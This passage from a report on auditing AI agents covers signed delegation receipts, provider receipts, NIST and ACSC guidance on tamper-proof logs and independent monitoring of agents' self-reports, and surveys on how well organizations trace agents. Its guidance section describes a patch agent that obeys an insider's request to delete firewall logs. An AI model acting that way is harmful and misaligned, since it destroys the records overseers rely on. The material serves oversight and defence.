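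*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a system that must log the decision before the action can run, so no action runs without a record. However, a logging failure would also block restarts. The system needs another log entry after the action to record the result.

A *signed delegation receipt* records what a person authorized before an agent started work. It is most useful when another company runs the agent, as with the outside repair company in the earlier example. Under the method that Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes, Maya and the repair company would do the following:

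1. The repair company shows Maya its instructions to the agent, the actions it wants permission for, any prohibitions and the time limits.
2. Maya signs a receipt that contains these terms and a hash of the instructions.
3. The software publishes the receipt to an append-only log, which establishes when she signed it.
4. The agent checks the receipt before each action and refuses anything it does not list.

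If the repair company later claims that Maya allowed rollbacks, the receipt can disprove this. Nelson also argues that the public log is enough to prove any departure from the agreed instructions, but this seems too strong because an auditor can compare hashes only after obtaining the instructions the agent actually used. Nelson works for Authproof, which offers a hosted version of the protocol, and the proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on December 15, 2026.

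In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the receiver sign a receipt for what it observed. The provider's receipt would contain the type of action, hashes of the input and output, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied". The provider would encrypt it for the retailer and publish it to a public log. A compromised agent could not forge this receipt, because only the provider has the signing key. But Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts, and that a dishonest service could sign a false one. In a dispute, Maya's receipt would show what she allowed, and the provider's would show what it reported doing.

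Even with both receipts and two complete logs, the restart during the payment backlog would look correct because it passed every check. To recognize the mistake, a reviewer would need to know what the agent had read, how large the backlog was and what happened to the payments afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends recording the purpose of each task and the tool outputs that influenced later decisions. It warns that the links between these records require the most resources to store and search. A person who understands the service would still have to decide whether the restart was sensible.

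### What current guidance asks for

So far, NIST has published more questions than requirements on agent identity. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable, and how to trace an agent's action back to a person's authorization. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST states more firmly in its August blog post that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, because sharing a person's credentials destroys accountability. NIST plans further publications and an online resource hub.

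The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is more specific about auditing. It asks organizations to:

- keep unified audit logs of all interactions between agents;
- prevent agents from writing to those logs, and hold any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it;
- log changes to identities and privileges;
- record the chain of grants whenever one agent delegates to another, and set an expiry time;
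- compare agents' own reports with system logs through independent monitoring;
- give priority to reviewing actions that a guardrail or a person stopped.

The guidance illustrates the danger of letting agents delete logs with an agent that installs security patches and can write almost anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The advice on unified logs is harder to apply between companies, since neither is likely to let the other control its records. Joining separate logs by request ID is a reasonable substitute.

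The joint guidance also refers readers to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks from a nonprofit software security group. The list includes identity and privilege abuse and insecure communication between agents. A company can use it to check that its negative tests cover the main risks, but still has to work out which requests its own systems must refuse.

### How many organizations can trace their agents

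Surveys suggest that most organizations would struggle to audit runs. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes cloud security, only 28% could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system across all their environments, and only 21% kept a real-time inventory of their agents. The survey collected 285 responses in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for it and helped write the questions.

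A second survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), received 228 responses in January. It found that 68% could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Borrowed identities are a likely reason, since 43% used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for this survey and helped write the questions.

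SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports on another survey, in which 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. It is unclear who paid for the survey.

The exact percentages warrant some caution because the answers are self-reported and the two known sponsors sell products for the problems the surveys found. The surveys also asked organizations about their own agents. Tracing a request into another company's systems is harder because that company may not keep or share the necessary records.
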